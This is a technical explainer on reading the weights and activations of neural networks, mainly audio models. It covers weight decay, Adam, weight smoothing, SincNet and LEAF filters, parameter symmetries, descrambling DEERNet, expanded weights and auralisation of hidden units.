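Many training procedures add a penalty on large weights, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the loss. The gradient of this penalty is λw, so the step becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η(δ₁x₁ + … + δₘxₘ)

The inputs still contribute nothing to u, but each step now multiplies u by 1 − ηλ. After T steps, the leftover noise is (1 − ηλ)ᵀ times its original size, as Melamed and colleagues also derive.

How much noise weight decay removes depends on the learning rate η and the decay coefficient λ. With λ = 0.0005, less than 1% of the noise remains after 100,000 steps if η = 0.1, but about 61% remains if η = 0.01. Two networks can therefore learn the same thing about the data and still produce weight plots that differ greatly in smoothness.

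Weight decay shrinks smooth and jagged patterns equally fast in directions where the data barely varies, so it doesn't penalise roughness itself. The plots get smoother because, in sound and images, those directions tend to be the high frequencies.

### Why Adam breaks the exact argument

Adam, a widely used training method, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. In the simplest version, which keeps no memory of past steps, every weight moves by the same amount and only the sign of its gradient matters. For the unit whose inputs are all multiples of (2, 1), the step is then proportional to (1, 1). This is the sum of (1.2, 0.6), which points along the inputs, and (−0.2, 0.4), which is at right angles to them. Adam can therefore change the part of the weights that plain gradient descent does not change.

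Ma and colleagues show this in a small experiment with three frequencies, one of which has no energy in the data. All the methods start with a weight of 0.02 at the empty frequency. Gradient descent leaves that weight unchanged. Adam increases it until the weight at the lowest frequency is close to its target, and the weight at the empty frequency never shrinks back. The excess reflects neither the task nor the starting noise.

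A weight whose input is always zero has a gradient of zero, so Adam does not move it. The original explanation for the speckled corners of the digit pictures therefore still holds under Adam, as long as there is no weight decay. The same argument fails for frequencies, because each frequency is a pattern across many weights, and Adam rescales those weights separately.

Weight decay needs a separate treatment too. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam rescales its gradient along with the rest, and the simple factor 1 − ηλ no longer applies. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) introduced AdamW, which takes the decay out of this rescaling:

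w ← w − ηλw − η m/(√v + ε)

Here m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives 0.01 as a common value for λ and describes AdamW as the default in many current frameworks. With that λ and a learning rate of 0.001, the decay term alone would leave 37% of the starting noise after 100,000 steps, but the last term can add new roughness in the same directions.

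### Smoothing only the plot

The simplest kind of smoothing changes the picture of the weights but not the network. *Automatic Instrument Recognition in Polyphonic Music Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Qian and Wang, 2015) describes a network that identifies which of 11 classes of instrument are playing in one-second clips of raw audio. Its first layer has 256 filters with 3,101 weights each. The paper uses stochastic gradient descent, which takes plain gradient steps on small batches, so the derivation above applies directly.

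Li and colleagues plotted the sorted frequency responses of the filters and found what looked like an auditory filterbank. They also plotted a sample of the filters as waveforms, many of which looked like shifted copies of each other. According to the caption, they low-pass filtered the weights "to remove noise", but the caption gives no cut-off frequency.

Filtering a weight vector in this way replaces each weight with a weighted sum of its neighbours:

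w̃ₙ = Σⱼ kⱼ wₙ₋ⱼ

Smoothing the weights with a kernel k multiplies the filter's frequency response by that of k. This removes everything above the cut-off frequency, whether it is noise from initialization or a feature the network learned. A filter tuned to a frequency above the cut-off looks like a nearly flat line after smoothing.

Smoothing can also create structure. Take a list of independent random numbers with variance s² (white noise) and replace each with the average of itself and its two neighbours on either side. Each average has variance s²/5. Two neighbouring averages share four of their five numbers, so their covariance is 4s²/25, and their correlation is

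(4s²/25)/(s²/5) = 0.8

Values two samples apart have a correlation of 0.6, and the correlation reaches zero only at five samples. The smoothed list therefore rises and falls in humps several samples wide. If the original numbers follow a normal distribution, the values change sign about once every two samples before smoothing and once every five after. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, the smoothed list looks like an irregular wave of roughly 1.6 kHz, a plausible frequency for a speech filter, even though it is only noise.

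The frequency response of the five-sample average is

H(f) = [1 + 2 cos(2πf/fₛ) + 2 cos(4πf/fₛ)]/5

The frequency response of a five-point moving average equals 1 at 0 Hz and first falls to zero at one-fifth of the sampling rate, which is 3.2 kHz for 16 kHz sampling. A 3.2 kHz wave repeats every five samples, so each average covers exactly one cycle and comes to zero. A filter that detects 3.2 kHz would therefore vanish from the smoothed plot. The response is negative between 3.2 kHz and the second zero at 6.4 kHz, so a 4.8 kHz wave appears upside down at a quarter of its height.

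Smoothing in this sense requires neighbouring values to be related, as successive samples are. Hidden units have no such natural order, so if they are arranged to make their plot smooth, the smoothness comes from the arrangement.

### Running the network with the smoothed weights

One can test whether the removed detail matters by putting the smoothed weights back into the network, leaving everything else unchanged, and measuring accuracy on test inputs. If the noise lies only in directions that the inputs never occupy, removing it won't affect accuracy. If accuracy falls, the smoothing has removed or distorted something the network uses. Li and colleagues report no such test, so we can't tell from their paper whether the low-pass filter removed only irrelevant noise or something the network uses.

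*Minnorm training* (2018) describes a more exact way to remove the leftover noise in linear networks, by deleting the part of the weights orthogonal to the training inputs. This pruning cannot change any output on the training data, and it keeps high-frequency detail wherever the data support it.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran a trained image network with smoothed kernels. The network was a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer design, trained with Adam on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its first-layer kernels cover three by three pixels. Wang and colleagues added to each weight a fraction ρ of each of its eight neighbours,

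wᵢⱼ ← wᵢⱼ + ρ · (sum of the eight neighbours)

and repeated the edge values where a neighbour was missing. They did not retrain the network afterwards. They treated a second network in the same way, after adversarial training, in which the training images include small changes designed to cause errors. The accuracy on unaltered test images was:

| ρ | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
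| 0 (no smoothing) | 85.6% | 70.7% |
| 0.10 | 81.5% | 69.1% |
| 0.25 | 74.3% | 66.7% |
| 0.50 | 67.4% | 65.3% |
| 1.0 | 63.1% | 63.8% |

At the strongest smoothing setting, the ordinary network lost 22 percentage points and the adversarially trained one lost only 7. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that adversarially trained networks have smoother kernels, so smoothing had less detail to remove. The ordinary network's larger loss suggests that some of the roughness in its kernels was useful.

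However, the rule adds neighbours without dividing by the total of the coefficients, so it also changes the size of the weights. At ρ = 1, a kernel with nine equal weights becomes nine times as large, and at ρ = 0.10 it grows by 80%. Later layers receive values outside the range they had in training, which could account for part of the loss. Dividing by 1 + 8ρ would keep the size of a uniform kernel constant and give a cleaner test of smoothing.

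The smoothing made the ordinary network somewhat harder to fool. Under one standard attack, which could change each pixel by up to 3% of its range, accuracy rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, still below the 10% that guessing would give.

Other evidence suggests that high-frequency detail is useful to image networks. Wang and colleagues found photographs that a network classified correctly from the high frequencies alone but wrongly from the low ones. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) concludes that standard networks depend more on high frequencies than networks trained to resist attacks do. But Ma and colleagues removed more than half of the frequency components from the training images with almost no effect on test accuracy.

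The effect of the training method is less clear. Ma and colleagues found that networks trained with Adam were more sensitive to high-frequency noise than those trained with stochastic gradient descent, which fits their three-frequency experiment. Wang and colleagues report that, of five training methods, only stochastic gradient descent led to marked use of high frequencies. However, Ma and colleagues measured the damage from added noise, while Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on filtered images.

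### Penalising rough weights during training

A second approach is to make the network learn smooth weights in the first place. The simplest penalty is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring weights. Feinman and Lake (2019), in *Learning a smooth kernel regularizer for convolutional neural networks*, use a more general one:

loss + λ wᵀΣ⁻¹w

The matrix Σ describes how strongly the weights at different positions in a kernel vary together. If Σ is the identity matrix, the penalty is the same as the ordinary penalty on large weights. For two weights with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the smooth pair (1, 1) has a penalty of 1.1 and the rough pair (1, −1) has a penalty of 10. The ordinary penalty is 2 for both.

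Feinman and Lake estimated Σ by training the same network design 20 times on coloured silhouettes from 20 classes and measuring the correlations among the learned kernel weights. They then used these correlations in the penalty for new networks with only a few training examples per class, and these generalised better than networks with the ordinary penalty. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) applies a related idea to image reconstruction. It uses correlations that weaken with the distance between weights in the same filter, because smoother filters lead to smoother images.

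A plot of weights trained with this penalty is at least accurate, since the network runs with those weights. But readers can't tell from it whether the data alone would have produced smooth filters. Rough detail is more informative than smooth shapes because it persisted despite the penalty, although the effects of Adam could also explain it.

### Restricting filters to a formula

The strictest approach allows only smooth filters. SincNet, the design that Ravanelli and Bengio propose, learns two numbers per filter, a lower cut-off frequency f₁ and an upper one f₂. A formula then supplies the weights:

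g[n] = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n), where sinc(x) = sin(x)/x

This is the difference between two low-pass filters, and it passes the band from f₁ to f₂. An exact version would need infinitely many weights, so SincNet cuts the formula off at L weights. It then multiplies the formula by 0.54 − 0.46 cos(2πn/L), a curve that fades towards the ends and reduces the ripples from the cut. A layer of 80 filters with 100 weights each has 160 adjustable numbers instead of 8,000.

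On a small set of 462 speakers, SincNet misidentified 0.85% of test sentences, compared with 1.65% for an otherwise standard network on raw samples. On a larger set of 2,484 speakers, the figures were 0.96% and 1.00%. The formula evidently helps most when data are scarce. With more data, the unrestricted filters did almost as well, even though they looked noisy.

In a plot of SincNet filters, only the position and width of each passband can reflect the data. The passbands always look clean because the filters cannot have noise or a second passband, so their clean shape is not evidence of what the network learned. The filters are also all symmetric, so they cannot differ in phase as learned waveforms do. Their gain is fixed too, and later layers determine how much each filter contributes.

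Coppieters de Gibson and Garner (2022), in *Low-Level Physiological Implications of End-to-End Learning of Speech Recognition*, trained a SincNet speech recogniser that started with 128 mel-spaced filters. After training, they counted only 39 narrow filters that together formed a filterbank, and many of the others had become much wider. To test whether the wide filters helped, they compared networks with fixed filters. Thirty narrow filters gave a phone error rate (the share of speech sounds the network gets wrong) of 18.0%, and adding 16 wider ones reduced it to 17.7%. The second network also had more filters, which may account for some of the small gain.

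*LEAF* (Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues, 2021) describes an audio front end whose filters are defined by a formula. In the first version, each of the 40 filters instead had 401 freely adjustable weights. These filters started as smooth band-pass filters on the mel scale, but after training their frequency responses were "very spiky rather than smooth" and spread widely across the frequency axis. Because the starting weights were not random, training must have produced the spikes. Zeghidour and colleagues point to the large number of free weights, which makes overfitting easier. Their experiments use the Adam training method, which may also have contributed.

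They therefore restricted the filters to Gabor functions, which are waves that swell and fade along a bell curve:

φ(t) = e^(2πift) · e^(−t²/2σ²)/(√(2π)σ)

The network learns two numbers for each filter, the centre frequency f and the duration σ, so the 40 filters have 80 adjustable numbers instead of 16,040. The frequency response is also a bell curve, centred on f, with a width proportional to 1/σ. The factor e^(2πift) represents a cosine and a sine wave at frequency f, and LEAF adds the squares of the two filter outputs. This largely removes the dependence on phase, so the plot cannot show a preference for a particular phase. A Gabor filter also cannot have several passbands, such as one for each harmonic of a note.

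Across eight tasks, from birdsong detection to language identification, LEAF had an average accuracy of 76.9%, compared with 72.9% for an earlier front end with unrestricted filters and 73.9% for a fixed mel filterbank. Much of the difference comes from other parts of the design, since LEAF averaged 74.6% when it used the same logarithmic compression as the mel filterbank. The comparison therefore gives only modest support for smooth filters themselves. The Gabor filters also start out on the mel scale, so their final spacing means little unless it is compared with their initial spacing.

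## Fully connected layers and the missing order of hidden units

SincNet and LEAF make filters readable by restricting what the weights can be. An ordinary fully connected layer has no such restriction, and a picture of its weight matrix usually looks like noise, even if the layer does something simple. Each row shows the weights of one hidden unit, and each column corresponds to one input number. In the first layer of an audio network, the columns are ordered by time or frequency, but the rows have no meaningful order, because the random starting weights largely determine which unit ends up with which filter, and training doesn't sort them.

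In the fully connected speech recogniser, sorting the rows by centre frequency could reveal the pattern because most units were individually band-pass filters. Sorting doesn't help if a layer distributes its computation over many units and no single row is readable. In deeper layers, the columns have no meaningful order either, because they correspond to the previous layer's hidden units.

### Changes that leave the output intact

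Reordering hidden units is one of several changes to the weights that don't affect what a network computes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists which changes are possible for each kind of unit. The main changes can be shown in a small network that takes two successive samples as input and has two hidden units and one output. One hidden unit adds the samples and the other subtracts them.

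| Version | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Activations for (3, 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1 and 2 | 4 and 2 | 8 |
| Units swapped | (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 2 and 1 | 2 and 4 | 8 |
| One unit rescaled | (10, 10) and (1, −1) | 0.1 and 2 | 40 and 2 | 8 |
| Units mixed | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and −1 | 3 and 1 | 8 |

Swapping units works for any activation function, as long as all units in the layer share it. Rescaling works for ReLUs because multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, and dividing the outgoing weights by that number undoes this. Any bias must be multiplied by that number too. A tanh unit allows sign reversal but not rescaling.

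In the mixed version, each new unit is a combination of the old ones, namely half their sum and half their difference. The outgoing weights reverse the mixing. For any invertible matrix Q,

W₂W₁x = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x

This holds only in a purely linear network. With ReLUs and the input (1, 3), the original units return 4 and 0, because the ReLU turns the difference of −2 into 0. The output is then 4. The mixed units return 1 and 3, and the output is 3 − 3 = 0.

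In the linear case, then, it makes no sense to ask whether the network "really" computes a sum and a difference or just copies its two inputs. Applying a nonlinear function to each unit separately removes most of this freedom. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) finds that activation functions create preferred axes and that a layer's activations tend to line up with them, which helps to explain why single units are often readable. The order of the rows is still arbitrary, and in a ReLU network their brightness is too, so a row ten times brighter than its neighbour may contribute no more to the output.

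### The same function with different hidden activations

The freedom is larger than in the small example. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every set of weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible training error. In a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy, they could choose weights that made the items' hidden activations form the outline of an elephant while keeping the outputs correct.

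They then ran a similar experiment on a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units trained on handwritten digits. They altered the trained network until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every image in the training set. The output scores could change, but Braun and colleagues also made changes that preserve the output exactly. For example, they added units with outgoing weights of zero, or duplicated a unit and halved the outgoing weights of both copies. These changes hid the digit classes in a table of how similar the activations are for each pair of images.

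High accuracy on new data does not narrow down the possible hidden activations, and in the linear networks neither does robustness to noise in the input. However, the networks most robust to noise in their weights all have the same hidden activations up to a rotation or reflection, so the similarities between inputs are fixed. The same is true of networks with the smallest total squared weights. Braun and colleagues describe which solutions exist, not which ones training finds, and their digit network had orderly activations before they rearranged it. Activations in the shape of an elephant are therefore possible, but should not be expected from ordinary training.

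*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. It shows that the changes it considers can all be made by adding, duplicating and rescaling features (the values a unit takes across the inputs). The more hidden units a ReLU network has, the more its table of similarities can vary without any change in its function, until the variation reaches a limit. Two networks that compute exactly the same function can have almost uncorrelated tables.

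Theiss and colleagues also show that each feature of the smallest tanh network computing a given function survives in every larger equivalent that these changes can produce, apart from its sign, scale and number of copies. The guarantee is slightly weaker for ReLU networks, where a filter may appear with all its signs reversed. A plot of a large first layer should therefore contain the filters the function needs, but it may also contain many that contribute nothing, and readers cannot tell the two groups apart from the first-layer weights alone. Under certain conditions, choosing the version with the smallest weights removes the useless features and scales the others by their contribution. Weight decay pushes a network toward this version but may not fully reach it.

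### Singular values

One way to read a matrix without relying on the order of its rows is singular value decomposition (SVD). It writes any weight matrix as

W = USVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the dot product of the input with a pattern vₙ, multiplies it by a singular value σₙ, and uses the result to scale a pattern uₙ across the hidden units. The input patterns are orthogonal to each other, as are the output patterns, and the singular values are ordered from largest to smallest.

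Shuffling the hidden units multiplies W from the left by a permutation matrix P. Since PW = (PU)SVᵀ, this changes the output patterns but not the singular values or the input patterns. The same holds if P is any orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection). In a first layer, one can therefore plot the input patterns along the time axis without knowing the order of the units.

Most of the terms may not be worth plotting. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) compares trained matrices with random ones and concludes that a large fraction of the weights stays random after training, while relatively few large singular values and their patterns hold what the network has learned. The singular values of a random matrix fill a predictable range. If the matrix has n rows and m columns of independent numbers with standard deviation s, the largest singular value is close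 to s(√n + √m). For a 256-by-256 matrix with s = 0.05, that is 0.05 × 32 = 1.6, so a singular value of 5 would be well above that range.

*Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) models a trained weight matrix as the sum of a signal and random noise, and interprets singular values outside the range expected from noise alone as signal. The rule can miss weak signals, because a learned pattern with a small singular value is hard to tell from noise.

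### The descrambler method

Amey, Keeley and colleagues (2021), in *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups*, try to restore an order to the hidden side of the matrix. They assume that the output of a layer is a meaningful signal in some arrangement, and they search for that arrangement:

1. Run the training set through the network and record the layer's weighted sums before the nonlinear function. This gives a table S with one row per hidden unit and one column per training input.
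2. Insert P⁻¹P after the weight matrix, which turns f(Wx) into f(P⁻¹PWx). The output stays the same, because P⁻¹P is the identity matrix.
3. Choose the orthogonal P that makes the columns of PS as smooth as possible. The quantity to minimise is ‖DPS‖², where D takes the second derivative along the hidden side.
4. Plot PW instead of W.
5. Fourier-transform both sides of PW. Each entry of the new matrix gives the strength with which the layer turns one input frequency into one output frequency.

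A hidden signal with the values (1, 3, 2, 4) has second differences of −3 and 3, whose squares add up to 18. In the order (1, 2, 3, 4), both second differences are zero, so this order scores better in step 3. P can mix units as well as reorder them, which gives it far more freedom than a sorting procedure. Without the restriction to orthogonal matrices, the search would return P = 0, which makes every signal flat.

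P⁻¹ undoes the mixing before the nonlinear function acts, so a row of PW is generally not the weight vector of any unit in the layer. A pattern in PW describes the linear part of the layer as a whole and does not show what a single unit responds to.

### DEERNet

Amey and colleagues tested the method on DEERNet, a network for double electron–electron resonance (DEER). In this technique, chemists attach two magnetic tags to a molecule and record an oscillating signal whose frequency depends on the distance between the tags. DEERNet takes 256 successive values of the signal and returns a distribution over 256 distances. The simplest version has two fully connected layers, and its raw first-layer weight matrix looks like noise.

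After descrambling, it shows interlocking waves, and the Fourier transform in step 5 makes them readable. An ordinary filter, which only weakens or passes each frequency, would have all its large entries on the diagonal. In DEERNet, Amey and colleagues identify three operations:

- a low-pass filter, which removes high-frequency noise
- a notch at zero frequency, which removes the part of the signal that doesn't oscillate
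- a rescaling of frequency, visible as a cubic curve in place of the diagonal

The rescaling fits the physics because the frequency of the signal is proportional to 1/r³, where r is the distance between the tags. Doubling the distance lowers the frequency by a factor of eight, but lowers its cube root by a factor of only two.

Amey and colleagues also had to descramble the second layer before applying SVD to it. The resulting input patterns looked like slightly distorted sine waves, and the output patterns looked like distorted Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family of curves for approximating smooth functions. They could not explain why the network had learned these particular polynomials.

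They report that SVD was informative only after descrambling, because the singular vectors of a scrambled matrix are also scrambled. This is true of the second layer, whose inputs are hidden units, but not of the first layer's input patterns, which an orthogonal P leaves unchanged.

### How much of the pattern comes from the method

One objection is that a search for smoothness will find something smooth in almost any matrix. Amey and colleagues point out that they look for smooth signals, not smooth weights, and that their method leaves the network unchanged, whereas a smoothness penalty during training would alter it. They also found the same interpretation in all 100 independently trained networks of the DEERNet ensemble, apart from details such as shifts and signs. This agreement rules out an accident of one training run, but not an artefact of the method, which would also appear in all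 100 networks.

Sule, Spencer and Czaja (2023) show in *On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling* that the best P finds the principal components of the hidden sums, the directions in which these sums vary most, and turns them into sine-like waves. The strongest component becomes the slowest wave, the next strongest becomes the next slowest, and so on.

Suppose two components have variances of 9 and 1, and two available waves have roughness 1 and 16. Pairing the stronger component with the slower wave gives a total roughness, weighted by variance, of 9 × 1 + 1 × 16 = 25, while the opposite pairing gives 9 × 16 + 1 × 1 = 145. The method therefore chooses the first pairing. It does the same for any layer, trained or not, so the waves along the hidden side come from the method rather than from training. If the inputs to the layer are uncorrelated and equally variable, the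 descrambled matrix is the SVD of W with sine-like waves in place of the output patterns uₙ.

This objection does not affect the three readings of the first layer equally. An orthogonal P preserves lengths, so ‖PWx‖ = ‖Wx‖ for every input x. If the layer suppresses constant or high-frequency inputs, the scrambled matrix suppresses them by the same amount. P therefore cannot have created the notch or the low-pass filter on the input side, and one can check both on the raw weights.

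The narrow range of output frequencies is much weaker evidence. Sule and colleagues computed P in four ways and found that the share of the matrix norm outside this range fell from 79% to between 1% and 8%, but the method itself puts strong components into slow waves.

The cubic curve is an intermediate case. It relates input frequencies to output frequencies, and the hidden layer has no frequency axis until P supplies one. The input patterns vₙ and their singular values do not depend on P, so Sule and colleagues compared the patterns, scaled by those values, with the singular vectors of the physical equation behind the training data. Fourier plots of both showed similar cubic streaks, though the network's were noisier. The theory behind this comparison treats DEERNet as linear, which it is not. Still, the comparison suggests that the first layer has learned something about the physics, even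 if the description "rescaling the frequency axis" comes partly from the method.

As a check, Amey and colleagues built a replacement for the whole network by hand. They used two standard digital filters for the notch and the low-pass filter, and a single matrix, fitted to simulated pairs of signals and distance distributions, to rescale the frequencies and convert the signals to distances. In the example they show, the replica's output agrees reasonably well with the known answer, but across a large collection of signals they sometimes had to adjust the filter bands.

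The replica shows that these operations are enough for the task. It is weaker evidence that DEERNet performs them, because any good solution has to remove noise and background. The fitted matrix would also probably account for much of the replica's performance, whatever the network had learned. A more direct test would replace the first layer with the hand-built filters and keep the trained second layer.

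Amey and colleagues have little regard for tests of that kind, and describe some current methods of explanation as variations of "poke it with a stick and see what happens", in which one changes something slightly and measures the effect. They argue that their own approach rests on firmer mathematics and can show how a network works as well as why it gives an answer. But the mathematics only guarantees that PW is a faithful rewriting of W, and someone still has to recognise what it shows. For example, a cubic curve is easier to spot if one knows about the 1/r³ law. Amey and colleagues call the amount of specialist knowledge they needed "discomfiting" and concede that a non-specialist might find the descrambled matrix as unreadable as before. Despite their criticism of other methods, they recommend establishing each layer's role with existing empirical methods before descrambling.

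### The speech denoiser

Amey, Keeley and colleagues (2019), in the preprint version of the same paper, also descrambled a network that removes noise from speech recordings. Its input is a block of spectrogram with 8 time steps of 129 frequencies each, laid end to end as 1,032 numbers. They trained the network without biases to make the analysis easier. The first-layer matrix again looked like noise, apart from a faint pattern that repeated every 129 columns.

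Neighbouring values in such an input need not form a smooth signal, so Amey and colleagues used a different criterion. They looked for the orthogonal P that moves as much of the matrix as possible onto its main diagonal. If the matrix were fully diagonal, each output would depend only on the corresponding input. About half of the norm moved to the main diagonal, where it formed a gentle low-pass filter. Most of the rest ended up on other diagonals, which connect a frequency at one time step with the same frequency at another. This may mean that the layer averages or cancels frequencies across time, but Amey and colleagues left the question to specialists in signal processing.

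Finding half of the norm on the diagonal is weak evidence of learned structure, because a random matrix can give a larger share. If W is a large square matrix of independent random numbers with singular value decomposition USVᵀ, then choosing P = VUᵀ gives PW = VSVᵀ, whose diagonal entries all lie close to the average singular value. These entries account for about 85% of the norm, or 72% of the squared norm. The comparison is rough, since the denoiser's matrix need not be square. The diagonals between time steps are better evidence of learned structure, because a random matrix would not produce them.

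### Multiplying weights across layers

Another way around the missing order is to skip the hidden units. In the two-unit example, multiplying the outgoing weights by the incoming weights gives W₂W₁ = (3, −1) for all four versions of the network, because swapping, rescaling and mixing cancel out. The product connects the input directly to the output, and both have a known order.

*Visualizing Weights* calls such products expanded weights and uses them to connect distant layers of an image network. In practice, one computes them by removing each nonlinear function, or replacing it with the closest linear one, and then taking gradients through the network. For a unit that responds to black-and-white patches surrounded by colour, the direct weights show only inputs from black-and-white detectors. The expanded weights go one layer further back and show that these inputs together make the unit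 respond more strongly when the centre lacks colour.

Products of this kind can mislead because they leave out the nonlinear functions. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of a boundary detector, which responds where fine texture meets a smooth area, whichever side the texture is on. In a simplified version, L and R are the amounts of fine texture on the left and right. One hidden unit computes ReLU(L − R), another computes ReLU(R − L), and the boundary detector adds the two. The expanded weight from L is 1 − 1 = 0, and the weight from R is also 0, but the detector's value is |L − R|. Adding texture on the left raises this value if the left already has more and lowers it if the right has more. These two effects cancel in the product, so a strong influence appears as none. Computing the gradient for a particular image, with the nonlinear functions left in place, would reveal the influence.

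When no nonlinear function separates two weight matrices, their product describes their combined effect exactly. An attention head, the part of a language model that computes how strongly one token (a word or word fragment) draws on another, scores each pair of tokens with such a product. The head's internal coordinates are arbitrary, but they cancel in the product. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a small model in which 20 features share ten dimensions and a head has to respond to one particular pair of features. After training, the product had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along those two features. Franco and colleagues prove that the alignment is exact if the features are spread evenly over all directions. Their evidence from the language models GPT-2 and Pythia is indirect,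 because they could not observe the features directly.

Even an exact product of weights can be large without being useful. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* expands the 2.9 million parameters of a one-layer model into about 331 million multiplied-out weights. Among the direct connections from the token "IN" to the next token, the largest favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This is probably because thousands of tokens share 256 dimensions, which creates accidental connections between unrelated tokens. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output barely changed the model's performance, but a weight's size was a poor guide to how much it mattered.

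In the same model, one feature is active at line breaks, but its largest direct weights come from a token's position in the text. Position also reaches the feature through the attention heads, with nearly the opposite effect, so the two contributions add up to a roughly constant value. Someone who plotted only the direct weights would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

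## Hidden activations in convolutional audio networks

Direct weights can mislead because they leave out other paths through the network, whereas an activation measured on a real input reflects every path. In convolutional networks, max pooling is another reason to look at activations. Choi, Fazekas and Sandler (2016), in *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Music Classification*, point out that max pooling passes on different positions for different inputs, so beyond the first layer the weights alone do not determine what a filter responds to.

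### The activation map of one clip

The simplest display plots one filter's activations at every position in a chosen layer's output for a single clip. The plot is a curve over time if the network takes raw samples, and a grid with axes for time and frequency if it takes spectrograms. Bright cells in the grid mark where the filter's activation was high.

Choi and colleagues trained a network on spectrograms to classify songs as ballad, dance or hip-hop. The network has five convolutional layers, each with 64 three-by-three filters, and it classified 75% of clips correctly. The weights of two first-layer filters change along the time axis but stay similar along the frequency axis. Choi and colleagues could tell from these weights alone that both filters detect onsets, the moments when sounds begin.

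A simplified onset-detecting kernel has three identical rows, (−1, 0, 1), with time running from left to right. If three neighbouring frequency bands hold a steady energy of 5, the positive and negative terms cancel and the sum is 0. If a drum hit raises all three bands from 0 to 5, the sum is 15. The activation map is therefore dark during a held note and bright at each drum hit. Many other first-layer filters were also onset detectors or suppressors, with slight differences.

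Maps from deeper layers are harder to read because each cell covers more of the input. A first-layer cell in this network covers 93 milliseconds and 86 Hz, while a fifth-layer cell covers 1,137 milliseconds and 1,270 Hz. A bright fifth-layer cell shows that something in that region activated the filter, but doesn't identify what it was.

### Playing a unit's activation as sound

To find out which part of the input was responsible, one can project the activation map back to the input. The method, called deconvolution, comes from Zeiler and Fergus's work on image networks. Yadav (2022), in *Interpreting Intermediate Feature Representations of Raw-Waveform Deep CNNs by Sonification*, applies it to raw audio in these steps:

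1. Run a clip through the network and record which position held the maximum in each pooling window.
2. Keep the activation map of one filter and set all others in that layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by returning each value to its recorded position and filling the other positions with zeros.
4. Set negative values to zero, then run the convolution in reverse, so that each activation adds a scaled copy of the filter's weights to the layer below.
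5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the input is reached.

For example, pooling the values (2, 5, 1, 3) in pairs gives (5, 3). Step 3 turns this back into (0, 5, 0, 3), so the smaller values are lost.

The result is a playable waveform in a raw-audio network, but a spectrogram without phases in a spectrogram network. To turn this spectrogram into sound, Choi and colleagues take the phases from the original clip and apply an inverse Fourier transform, a procedure they call auralisation. They listened to the results for four pieces: a Bach piano solo, two pop songs and a hip-hop track by Eminem.

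In the second layer, Choi and colleagues found a stricter onset detector, a filter that picks out bass notes, and others that keep a note's harmonics but drop its attack. One third-layer filter isolated the kick drum with very good sound quality, and another responded to the onsets of voices and piano but only weakly to hi-hats and snares. By the fifth layer the sounds were hard to name, and they call several of these filters "textures". One of them was completely inactive on the Eminem track, which they take as a hint that it helps the network recognise hip-hop. This is weak evidence, because only one of the four tracks was hip-hop.

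They also tested the network on 224 synthetic signals, which combined seven instruments, eight chord types and four keys. For each layer, they measured how strongly the back-projected spectrograms correlated between signals that differed only in instrument, chord type or key. Changing the key had the least effect throughout the network. Changing the instrument had the most effect in the first layer, but by the fifth layer all three changes had similarly small effects. The small effect of key makes sense for a genre classifier, since key matters little for genre. However, pooling discards small shifts in time and frequency even without training, so an untrained network might show part of the same trend.

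An auralised sound also depends heavily on the clip, which supplies the phases and the pooling positions, so a recognisable sound does not by itself show that a filter has learned anything. For example, in Yadav's plots of sonifications during training, several filters returned a full spectrogram at the first saved checkpoint, including some that later became inactive.

Yadav compared two versions of a network with 11 convolutional blocks, one trained with sound-event labels and one trained without labels. The second used contrastive training, which makes the network's outputs similar for two segments of the same recording and dissimilar for segments of different recordings. In the version trained with labels, the clearest sonifications came from layers 3 to 7 and included a dentist's drill and a buzzing insect. Layers 8 to 11 returned mostly high-frequency noise. In the contrastive version,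 deep layers still returned recognisable sounds, such as rap lyrics without the backing music.

When Yadav built classifiers on successively deeper layers of the labelled version, the deep layers considerably improved accuracy on a related sound-event task, despite the noise. They may hold cues that help to tell classes apart but do not correspond to any audible event.

Yadav also subtracted the sonification of each layer's most active filter from the input, and recognition became much worse. He concludes that sonifications contain sounds the network needs. But the procedure rescales each sonification to the peak amplitude of the clip, so the subtraction can add sound as well as remove it. For example, where the clip has a value of 0.1 and the sonification 0.5, the result is −0.4. Yadav does not report subtracting an unrelated signal of the same size, which would show how much of the decline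 comes from distortion alone.

### The clips that activate a unit most

A third way to examine a hidden unit is to rank a large collection of clips by how strongly they activate it and listen to those at the top. In *SoundNet*, Aytar, Vondrick and Torralba (2016) ranked sounds in this way for a network trained on two million videos without sound labels. Existing image networks labelled the video frames with objects and scenes, and SoundNet learned to predict these labels from the raw sound. For units in the last hidden layer, Aytar and colleagues showed the video frames that matched the most activating sounds. They report that the network appears to have learned detectors for sounds such as chirping birds and cheering crowds.

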